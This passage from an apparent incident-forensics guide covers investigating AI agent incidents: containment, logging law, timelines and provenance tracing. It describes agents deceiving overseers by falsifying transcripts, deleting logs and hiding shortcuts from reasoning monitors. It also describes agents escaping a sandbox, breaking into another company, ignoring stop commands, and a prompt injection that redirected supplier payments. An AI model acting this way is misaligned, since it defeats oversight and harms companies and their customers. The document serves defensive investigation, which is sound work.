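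The setting is easy to miss because basic records are produced without it. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that the instrumentation library for OpenAI's models emits standard spans and metrics by default but must be explicitly set to capture prompts and answers. The format is also still in "Development" status, and TrueFoundry (2026), which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the project's new repository for it had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep emitting the old format until someone switches it, so two agents in one company may produce records in different formats.

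Each agent framework also needs its own connection to OpenTelemetry. Building one takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the result.

### The first hours

Brezinski and Killalea tell responders not to shut a machine down until they have collected the evidence. That advice is hard to follow when an agent is still sending payments, because it can send more while they work. Killing its process stops the harm but also destroys the context held in memory, which may be the only record of what led to the payments.

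AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for the first four hours, resolves much of this by separating the agent's ability to act from its ability to run. Responders take away its access first and leave the process alive. With a few adjustments, the sequence is:

1. Write down the time in UTC. If anyone is in physical danger, stop the agent by whatever means is fastest and accept the loss of evidence.
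2. Revoke the agent's credentials at the services it uses, such as the bank, the mailbox and the supplier database.
3. Suspend the process, or pause the virtual machine and take a snapshot. Either keeps the memory intact.
4. Disconnect the machine from the network if the agent might have other credentials or routes out. Do this before suspending it if harm is continuing.
5. Look for anything the agent left running elsewhere, such as scheduled jobs, subagents or new accounts.
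6. Copy the live session and process memory, then the agent's files, then the records of the model provider and the other services. Ask the provider the same day to preserve its logs, which it may keep for 30 days or less.
7. Have each witness write an account separately, before they compare notes.

Responders should kill the process only if the harm continues after they have tried everything else. They should photograph the screen first if they can, and note who decided to kill the process.

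Once the credentials are revoked, suspending the agent before disconnecting it seems safer than the playbook's order, which puts disconnection first to avoid interfering with the agent itself. Brezinski and Killalea warn that some malicious programs wipe evidence when they detect that they are offline. Disconnection can also destroy evidence from an ordinary agent. The wholesaler's harness cannot reach its rented model without a network, so it may crash or exit with an error and lose the context. Revoking credentials has a milder drawback. The agent keeps running, and repeated refusals lengthen the conversation and may trigger compaction, so responders should not wait long before suspending it.

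Revocation also works only for credentials that somebody knows about. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with credentials they had found on the internet, and revoking the credentials OpenAI had issued would not have stopped them from using the ones they found.

According to the playbook, telling the agent to stop is worth trying once but is not something to rely on. When the OpenClaw agent deleted an inbox at Meta, it continued despite repeated stop commands until its operator killed the process at the machine. The playbook draws on public accounts of such incidents and describes itself as not yet tested in the field.

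The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre prefers containment that a company can reverse, such as limiting the agent to read-only tools or requiring a person's approval for serious actions. This suits a business that cannot do without its agent for a week, but someone must take the snapshot first, because an agent that can only read company data may still update its own memory.

The wholesaler is in an easier position on Friday, because the payments ended three days earlier. It should first ask the bank to recall the money, then block the agent's access and suspend the agent before copying anything. According to the manifest, the IT lead copied the email at 10:20 and the memory file at 10:43. That order is harmless if the agent was already suspended, but if it was still handling invoices, it could have changed the file during those 23 minutes. The model provider's usage record arrived only on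 Monday, and the wholesaler should have requested it on Friday.

### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires such logs, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. It does not mention prompts, context windows or model versions.

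activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the duty of providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws can change the period, particularly data protection law, and financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also obliges deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk.

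These three articles do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

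Technical standards for these duties are also pending. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has issued a non-binding guide to record-keeping. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* (2026) finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

An agent that pays a furniture wholesaler's suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, so these articles would not require the wholesaler to keep a log even after 2028. Its insurer could still demand one as a condition of cover.

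## Can the agent's own records be believed?

A company that keeps full logs still has to persuade an insurer or a court to believe them. Part of an agent's record may be missing, something may have altered it, or the agent may have written something false. A hash taken when the record is collected can reveal only later changes, not whether the record was already incomplete, altered or false.

The invoice agent's false note about the timber supplier's bank details, for example, could be complete and unaltered and still mislead a reader.

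In the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own transcripts, and outside investigators then had to work out how much of the record they could trust.

### Missing records

Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To measure what was missing, they used a copy of the agents' message board, which came from a different system. They picked messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found the writer's transcript for only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 such messages and concluded that the original set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

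OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. Together with the earlier set, and allowing for overlap, this gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts. They drew a new sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the exact tool call behind each message. It found the call for 93 messages. It linked six more to an agent in the set but could not find the exact action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's container (its isolated computing environment) had erased that part. The remaining message had no identifiable author.

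From this they estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. So the set includes nearly all the agents, but the transcripts are missing some of what those agents did. A separate calculation put the loss from container resets at 3 to 4% of activity, which is consistent with these estimates.

A sample of 100 is small, though. With 93 finds, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 86% to 97%. One message without an author is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%".

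The check would also miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever posting on the board, because the sample was drawn from the board, and agents sometimes exchanged files elsewhere. The board itself could have been altered, since agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy.

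The wholesaler has so few records that it can use the same method without sampling. The IT lead can check the transcript for a tool call matching each change that the supplier database logged under the agent's account on 10 November, and each payment order at the bank. A change with no matching call would mean the transcript is incomplete or altered, or that someone else used the agent's credentials.

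### Falsified records

OpenAI's agents had a motive for falsifying their transcripts. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution and had found a way to cheat, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI was not running such a scorer.

A search of the transcripts found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of them, about 7% of the total. At those points the transcript does not match what happened. The real number is probably higher, because the search missed known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering.

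All the cases the investigators saw were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but a good enough forgery would leave nothing to find. They argue against one on the grounds that a forgery that erases its own traces is far more sophisticated than these crude tests, so they would expect to have seen intermediate attempts. That seems reasonable if they saw most of the agents' activity, which is one more reason the completeness check mattered.

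Agents also tried to remove log entries. Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempt up to 13 July, when the period they examined ended. The investigators read log files that a separate mechanism had recorded, not the ones that agents could edit. A company choosing a harness should probably look for that separation first. Some doubt remains because a container reset wipes recent entries, so the transcripts might not show that an agent had succeeded in causing one, and because agents broke further into OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July.

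OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues report altered results in the transcripts they received. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI was describing other runs. Neither report explains the difference, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

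A manifest can prevent this kind of confusion by stating which system wrote each log and whether the agent could write to it. The 96 transcripts also make AgentDFIR's label "observed" less useful, since a tool call in a transcript is not proof that the call ran.

### Reasoning text as evidence

Chains of thought helped expose the tampering. OpenAI found that the models reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the graders. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chains of thought and found none. This is odd, because a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. One explanation the researchers offer is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so its models may never have learned to expect graders to read them.

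*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when that separation failed in a training run at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

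Researchers at OpenAI had already produced a similar effect on purpose, in experiments described in *CoT Monitoring*, by building a monitor of the agents' reasoning into the training reward. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, they still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

Not all training pressure has this effect. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* sorts rewards by whether they conflict with readable reasoning. In one task, where a model had to keep track of coin flips, a penalty on length led it to use abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with confidence. Rewards that were neutral towards the reasoning, or aligned with it, left it readable. An investigator would therefore want to know how the provider trained the model, but a customer like the wholesaler usually cannot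 find out.

These results suggest giving more weight to admissions in reasoning text than to omissions. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." That is good evidence that the model had registered the limit, since the agent had no obvious reason to invent it. But if the planted instructions never appear in the invoice agent's reasoning, the wholesaler can conclude very little. Even before the training error, Google's model took some shortcuts that did not appear in its reasoning.

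How far an investigator can rely on reasoning text also depends on what the text is needed for. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* accepts that a chain of thought does not represent the model's full computation, but argues that for most practical purposes it does not have to. The paper focuses instead on monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of the model's conduct, such as whether it will cause harm. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to raise an alarm. Forensic work often needs more, because reasoning text could be a reliable sign of misconduct and still give the wrong reason for it. The wholesaler, for example, already knows that the agent changed the account and wants to know whether the attachment was the reason.

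The difficulty of a task may also affect how much an agent's written reasoning reveals. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises Google's tests as showing that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Breaking into a company's servers takes a lot of working out, so much of the plan is likely to appear in the text, whereas changing an account number takes so little that the text may not reveal it. The wholesaler also has only the provider's summary of the reasoning, which may have left out the one relevant sentence.

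### Asking the agent afterwards

If someone asks the agent on Friday why it changed the account, it will compose a new answer from whatever is in its context window at that moment. The model keeps nothing from Tuesday's computation beyond what the harness saved. If the harness loads the memory file, the agent will probably answer that the supplier confirmed its new bank details. The clerk may take this as confirmation of the note, although the agent is only repeating the note.

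Something similar happened in the Hugging Face incident. One agent lost part of its history in a container reset and later came across its own messages on the board. Its reasoning shows that it did not remember sending them. If an investigator had asked, the agent might have denied writing the messages, and the denial would have been consistent with everything in its context.

An agent can also give a misleading account at the time of the action. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official Kaggle and Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its chain of thought, the model recognised the rule that applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its answer to the user. This is a single case, but it suggests that the final answer deserves less trust than the reasoning when the two disagree.

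Questioning the agent can still produce leads, such as a file nobody had thought to check. It is safer to question a copy of the agent after collection, so that the exchange does not alter the evidence. The answers belong with the analysis, not with the raw evidence.

### Records the agent could not write

Fortuna's *When the AI lies to its own logs* calls a log that the agent can write to "an untrusted witness". The best way to test such a log is to compare it with a record that the agent could not write to.

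OpenAI and Hugging Face used this kind of comparison to establish that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI reports that, besides the matching credentials and server name, both investigations had found the same account on a third company's storage service. Each company had gathered its evidence without knowing what the other held, which makes a chance match hard to believe. The transcripts also support Hugging Face's report that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, since they show agents finding their access revoked at that time.

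For the invoice case, the comparison might look like this.

| Claim | Independent record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The attachment contained planted instructions | Original email on the mail server | Whether the harness passed that text to the model |
| The agent changed the account number | Change log of the supplier database | Whether the agent or someone with its credentials made the change, and why |
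| Three payments went to the new account | The bank's record of the transfers | Why the agent ordered them |
| The supplier had confirmed its new details | The supplier's staff, and phone and email records | Nothing important: the supplier denies it |
| A particular model version produced the output | The provider's usage record | What text the model received |
| The agent did nothing else that morning | Access logs of every service it could reach | Activity on services that keep no log |

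A record's independence depends on what the agent could access at the time, not on which team kept it. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created in Artifactory. A separate team may well have run that server, but an investigator could not assume that its logs from those days had been inaccessible to the agents. At the wholesaler, someone should confirm that the agent's database account could edit supplier records but not the log of changes.

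An independent system's records can also include text that the agent supplied. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and described it as temporary network diagnostics. The repository's log is good evidence of which account submitted the change and when, but the description is only the agent's claim, and it was false. The payment reference on a bank transfer is also only a claim if the agent filled it in.

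### AI systems as analysts

The AI system that wrote up this episode for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that the submission was malicious and its description deceptive. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, at an estimated cost of about $400,000 in model use, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

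Investigators may first have trouble getting a model to read the evidence. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried would not process its attack logs, and Wijk and colleagues also ran into safety filters until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. Its staff also used GLM-5.2 to list the credentials that the intruder had touched and to separate real damage from decoy activity. The company did not publish an estimated error rate for these tasks.

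Wijk and colleagues are more open about errors. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so the investigators worry that their report makes the attackers' reasoning look more innocent, or the attackers' coordination more impressive, than it was.

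The most awkward possibility is that the analysts lied. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis, was also one of the two models in the attack, where its agents had cooperated with others in work they knew was not allowed. Reading many pages of such cooperation might have encouraged the analysts to cooperate too. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of lying but are not confident that they would have caught one.

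Several of their precautions would suit other investigations:

- A plain text search selected most of the transcripts, so no model decided which agents were relevant.
- Known cases showed how much a search had missed. This is how they learned that 96 was a minimum.
- OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, against which they could test the times they had reconstructed.
- When a classifier could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tampering with the scorer, they merged the two categories in their charts.

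They also checked passages by hand, which was hard because a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without many pages of context. A second AI opinion was not much help in the case of the false description. Another analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

A model from a different developer would probably be a better second reader, since it is less likely to share the first model's tendencies or to be related to a model under investigation. Hugging Face had this advantage by luck, because it did not yet know whose model it was investigating. An analysis agent should also work on copies and be unable to send messages or change records. In the wholesaler's case, it will have to read an attachment written to take control of an AI agent.

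Even so, Wijk and colleagues judge that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. They think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they are less confident in their findings than they would be for an incident small enough to read by hand. In the invoice case, the transcript covers a single morning's run, so one person can read all of it and should do so before asking a model to summarise it.

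## How is the timeline built?

A timeline merges the records of all the systems involved into one sequence, and much of the work goes into resolving contradictions between them. In the invoice case, the wholesaler's mail gateway (the server that scans incoming email) logged the attachment at 14:22:50 on 10 November, but the transcript shows the agent reading it at 14:22:31. By these timestamps, the agent read the file 19 seconds before it arrived, and an insurer could use that to argue that the attachment had nothing to do with the payments.

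### Merging the records

Every system writes its log in its own format, so the investigator first converts each record to one schema, a fixed set of fields such as time, system, account, action, outcome and a pointer to the original line in the package. The investigator also converts all times to UTC and keeps the original time in a separate field. For example, the wholesaler's supplier database logs local time, which is an hour ahead of UTC in November, so an entry stamped 15:23:09 becomes 14:23:09.

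Identifiers then link records from different logs. A run identifier marks one execution of the agent, a session identifier marks a conversation that may cover several runs, and a request identifier marks a single call to the model or another service. Two records with the same request identifier almost certainly belong together. However, systems often don't pass their identifiers to each other. The wholesaler's harness numbers its tool calls but does not send the numbers to the supplier database, so the investigator has to match the two logs by account name, supplier number and time. That match is an inference, though a strong one if the supplier's record changed only once that day.

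If someone exported the same log twice, the second copy can be deleted. But the transcript and the supplier database each recorded the change of account, and deleting either record would remove corroboration, so the timeline should show one event with two sources. If matching records aren't merged, the same event is counted more than once. Wijk and colleagues built a dataset of about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages from the transcripts, although the agents' message board held little more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of the excess probably came from messages that the researchers failed to match between writer and reader. They think more of it came from messages that agents tried to post and couldn't, which is why the schema needs a field for the outcome of each action.

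Low-level actions also need grouping into episodes. The copy of the message board had about 1.2 million entries, and more than a million of them were fragments of roughly 5,900 files that agents had split up to post. File sharing made up 87% of the board by number of entries, but less than a tenth when each whole file or message is counted once.

Each line of the timeline should show whether a record contains the event or the investigator inferred it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* uses four labels: "confirmed" for a claim that named evidence supports, "assessed" for a named source's interpretation, "unknown", and "corrected" for a statement that a later, dated statement changes.

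Each gap in the record gets its own line in the timeline, with its start, its end and the reason for it, if known. Merging logs can reveal gaps that don't show in a single log. Wijk and colleagues found three messages that appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after their likely authors' transcripts ended. Those transcripts were probably incomplete, although an automatic script sent the last message and could have kept running after its agent stopped.

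### Correcting the gateway's clock

An agent cannot read a file before it arrives, so at least one of the wholesaler's two clocks must be wrong, and the two disagree by at least 19 seconds. Somebody has to measure the clocks to find out which is wrong and by exactly how much.

On Friday the IT lead compares the machines with a public time server. The agent's server and the mail server are correct to within a second, and the gateway is 40 seconds fast. Clocks drift and software sometimes resets them, so the gateway's error could have been different on Tuesday, and the lead checks it against that day's email headers. Each server that handles a message adds its own time to the header. In every message from Tuesday, the gateway's time is 38 or 39 seconds later than the mail server's, even though the gateway handled the message first. Allowing a second or two for delivery, the lead concludes that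 the gateway was also 40 seconds fast on Tuesday. The attachment therefore arrived at 14:22:10, 21 seconds before the agent read it.

Dubach recommends recording model actions, tool calls, identity events and network events on one clock. That would have avoided the problem at the wholesaler, but a company cannot make its bank or model provider use the company's clock, so it will usually still have to correct some timestamps.

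The merged timeline below runs up to the change of account. Item numbers refer to the manifest, and "observed" means that a record contains the event.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:22:10 | The email and its attachment reach the gateway | Item 1 (gateway's time 14:22:50, less 40 seconds) | Observed, time corrected |
| 14:22:12 | The mail server delivers the email to the accounts mailbox | Item 1 | Observed |
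| 14:22:31 | The agent opens the attachment | Item 2 | Observed |
| Between 14:22:31 and 14:22:48 | The harness adds the attachment's text to the context window | Reconstruction from items 1 to 4 | Inferred |
| 14:22:48 | The agent looks up the timber supplier's record | Item 2 | Observed |
| 14:23:09 | The agent changes the supplier's account number | Items 2 and 5 (database time 15:23:09, local) | Observed in both, link between them inferred |
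| Whole period | No runtime log from the harness | List of gaps | Gap |

### Order and cause

The corrected order resolves the insurer's objection but doesn't show what caused the change. The agent also looked up the supplier's record in between, and something there might have prompted it. A timeline can only rule out causes, by showing that they happened after the change.

Readers tend to assume that each event in a table led to the next. OpenAI's table of key events has eight entries for the evening of 26 May that describe agents using Hugging Face's site, for example to create a private dataset and set up a proxy to the internet. These entries look like preparation for the attack because they appear above the entries for July. OpenAI explains in the narrative part of the same report that this activity came from an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence of a connection.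 A short note in the table saying so would have prevented the misreading.

### Hugging Face's 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, released on 27 July 2026, is the largest published timeline of an agent incident. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters over roughly four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

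Much of the evidence came from a code sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. OpenAI's agents had taken it over before the attack and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. Its staff reconstructed the shell commands from these logs and matched them with Hugging Face's own records from its API and the servers that process datasets. Those records alone would probably have shown only the actions that reached Hugging Face's systems.

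The timeline is incomplete because Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox logs and, with the help of an AI model, deciphered most but not all of the payloads that the agents had split up and encrypted. The count of 17,600 is therefore a minimum. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
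| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test sandbox, setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's server clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

The low number for 10 July could mean a quiet day or a missing log. OpenAI's table has only one entry for that day, which fits a quiet day, but the table lists only key events. The peak on 11 July is more certain, because Wijk and colleagues found that message board traffic peaked on the same day, and the board's records came from OpenAI's side.

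The clusters average fewer than three actions each, so clustering alone did not make the material readable. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the same data, adds a higher level of nine phases, each with the times of its first and last recorded action. According to Fortune (2026), most of the actions failed. Leaving out the failures would make the intruder seem to have known the way in from the start, and would hide which defences held. A cluster can reduce a long series of failed attempts to one line that a reader can still expand.

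The two companies' timelines differ on when the agents first broke into the outside sandbox. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's timeline puts the agents' first recovered command with administrator rights there at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table dates the first execution of code there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. A wrong clock could explain the difference, but incomplete records seem likelier, because the "first" event in a timeline is usually the earliest one that somebody found. OpenAI's table also shows agents sharing a full recipe for breaking into the sandbox at 03:32, so a first success at 04:01 is quite plausible, and OpenAI may have had no record of it.

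A third party's records can also help check the timeline. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. An outside security firm logged uploads to them from 17:01:52 UTC on 11 July to 01:38:36 the next day. Those times fit OpenAI's timeline, in which agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the firm copied its times from the repositories' own histories, because those come from Hugging Face's servers.

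### Action times that the transcripts lacked

Wijk and colleagues had transcripts that gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told them that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so they estimated them.

The investigators began with moments when the real time happened to appear in an agent's transcript, for instance because the agent ran the "date" command or received a web page with a fresh date in its header. Many of these readings existed only because agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. A program extracted the readings and rejected any that contradicted the order of the transcript or its start and end times. For the early part of a run, the investigators sometimes used the creation time of the agent's first post on the message board.

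The method interpolates in a straight line between two known times, counting each message in the transcript as one step. If an agent saw the time at 10:00:00 and again 20 steps later at 10:10:00, the method puts step 5 at 10:02:30. This works when steps take about equally long. If step 2 was a command that ran for eight minutes, step 5 happened at about 10:08:25, and the estimate is almost six minutes early. Before the first known time and after the last, the method extends the line only if at least four nearby known times fit it well. Otherwise it uses the recorded start or end of the run.

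To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. They point out that the test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so most of the tests fall where estimating is easy.

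Wijk and colleagues also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen the time, and those readings were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and their estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes. Because only ten estimates were checked, up to a quarter of such estimates could still be further off. The check also did not cover the beginnings and ends of runs, where Wijk and colleagues warn that errors may reach hours.

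Timing errors of a few minutes matter a good deal when deciding which of two agents had an idea first, but hardly at all for a chart of messages per hour. Dependencies also help establish the order of events, since an agent can only read a message that another has already written. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing messages to their writers and readers to reconstruct what happened.

### Detection, decisions and notifications

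A timeline that lists only the agent's actions cannot show whether people could have stopped them. OpenAI's table includes some of the company's response on 19 July. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had stolen access tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys. At 15:59 they gained full control of one of the underlying servers, and at 16:48 an agent created an administrator account. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

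According to the narrative, OpenAI stopped the runs shortly after it investigated the alert. That may be accurate, but the table doesn't record when a person first looked at the alert, so a reader can't tell how much of the delay was waiting and how much was investigation. These two kinds of delay would need different remedies. The alert of 27 June, Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, OpenAI's two contacts with Hugging Face and OpenAI's own disclosure on 21 July are also in the narrative but not in the table.

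Hugging Face's first disclosure has a similar gap, as it does not give the time of the first signal. The intruders moved through the company's clusters over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that a signal went unanswered for a while.

The wholesaler's timeline should therefore continue to Friday, with entries for the supplier's phone call, the request to the bank and the decision to block the agent. Each entry for a decision should name the person who made it and include what that person knew at the time.

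### Keeping superseded versions

Timelines change as evidence arrives. In the version of Hugging Face's account that Willison (2026) quoted on 28 July, the outside sandbox ran on a third-party provider's infrastructure. In the version Schneier quoted on 3 August, a user of that provider hosted the sandbox, which shifts the apparent responsibility from the provider, Modal, to one of its customers. Dubach dates this correction to 30 July and lists another, in which Hugging Face distinguished the length of the whole campaign from the roughly two and a half days that the agents spent inside its systems. He argues that such changes are a reporting failure only if an organisation makes them silently. More may follow, since *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Swarm traces' reconstruction from public traces, reported many previously unknown actions as late as 25 September.

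Old versions also show which decisions rested on a mistake. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was a stage of a joint project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an important agent. Their report includes a dated account of what they had seen and believed after each visit, so anyone who acted on an earlier draft can see what has changed.

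At the wholesaler, version 1 of the timeline is item 10 in the manifest and used the gateway's uncorrected time. Version 2 should go in as a new item, together with the clock measurements and a sentence explaining the change. If the insurer has already received version 1, it will want to know why version 2 shows the attachment arriving 40 seconds earlier, and it can use the measurements to check the explanation.

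## How is a harmful action traced back to its cause?

The timeline shows that the invoice agent opened the attachment 38 seconds before it changed the timber supplier's account number, so the attachment could have caused the change. An investigator does a provenance walkback from the payments to find other possible causes.

### The provenance graph

A walkback needs the links between events as well as their order. Investigators can draw these links as a provenance graph, in which arrows show what depended on what. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a widely used vocabulary for such graphs, called PROV, which has three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data, such as the attachment. An activity is something that happens, such as a tool call. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so a clerk can be a PROV agent too.

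| PROV link | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity took in an entity | The model call took in the attachment's text |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The tool call produced the new account number in the supplier record |
| wasInformedBy | One activity relied on the output of another | The tool call relied on the model call that requested it |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had responsibility for an activity | The invoice agent made the payments |
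| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another | The invoice agent acted for the accounts department |

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary to AI agents. It represents each model call as a separate activity linked to the prompt, the model's settings and the response, and it links each tool call to the model calls it relied on. The researchers' software records this information while the agent runs. They tried it on a 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer of metal affects its decision about the next, so an early mistake can spread through thousands of layers. The trial was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished.

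Most companies have no such software, so an investigator has to build the graph afterwards. The transcript often already contains many of the links. Gruber and Hilgert describe how each line of an OpenClaw transcript has its own identifier and the identifier of the line it follows from.

### The backward search

The method is older than AI agents. In 2003, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan built BackTracker, a tool that traces how an intruder got into a Linux computer. It recorded which programs started other programs and which files they read or changed. An administrator selected one suspicious file or program, and BackTracker searched the record backward, keeping only the events that could have affected that item. For one attack, this reduced a day's log of about 1.2 million events to 9,825, and a few filtering rules then reduced those to 28.

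Adapted to an agent's records, the search looks like this:

```
graph = {harmful action}, with its time as the cutoff
for each link in the records, from latest to earliest:
    if it leads into an item in the graph before that item's cutoff,
    and the item is not an endpoint:
        if the link's source is not yet in the graph:
            add the source, with the link's time as its cutoff
            if a stopping rule applies, mark it as an endpoint
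        add the link
```

The cutoff excludes events that happened too late to have influenced the action being traced. For example, the agent changed the supplier's account and then wrote a false note that the bank details had been confirmed. The search leaves out this note, even though it is in a memory file that the agent had read earlier, because the agent wrote it after the change.

Without stopping rules, the search would continue back to the day someone installed the server. Four rules cover most cases:

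- The item came from outside the company, like an email from a stranger.
- A person made the decision, so the next step is to ask that person.
- The item had not changed for a long time before the incident. BackTracker hid files that programs had read but not changed during the period under study. An old system prompt can stay in the graph as a standing condition, without its history.
- The records run out.

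The last kind of endpoint belongs in the list of gaps, because the cause may be further back. Readers of a diagram can easily mistake this endpoint for an origin.

### The search in the invoice case

Starting from the first payment, the investigator finds the following chain:

1. The payment of 14,500 euros used the account number in the supplier record.
2. A tool call had put that number there at 14:23:09.
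3. A model call had requested the tool call.
4. The model call had used everything in its context window, which included the system prompt, the tool list, the email with its attachment, the supplier's old record and the agent's memory file.
5. The attachment had come from an outside sender, so that branch ends.
6. The memory file contained a note from Sunday 8 November, two days earlier. According to the note, the timber supplier was changing banks, would send its new details on Tuesday, and had the accounts department's approval.
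7. The agent had written the note after reading an email from the same outside sender.

Nobody at the wholesaler had looked at Sunday's run, because nothing harmful happened in it. The manifest lists only Tuesday's transcript, so the investigator now has to collect Sunday's transcript and email as new items. The change now has two possible causes. The attachment may have been enough to cause it, or the agent may have obeyed the attachment only because its memory contained an approval that the accounts department never gave.

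An investigator who searches only the session in which the harm occurred will miss causes that lie in earlier sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent stores a confidential forecast on day 1 and copies it into a report on day 4. An existing tracking system tested in the paper covered only the second session, so it could not connect the report to the stored forecast.

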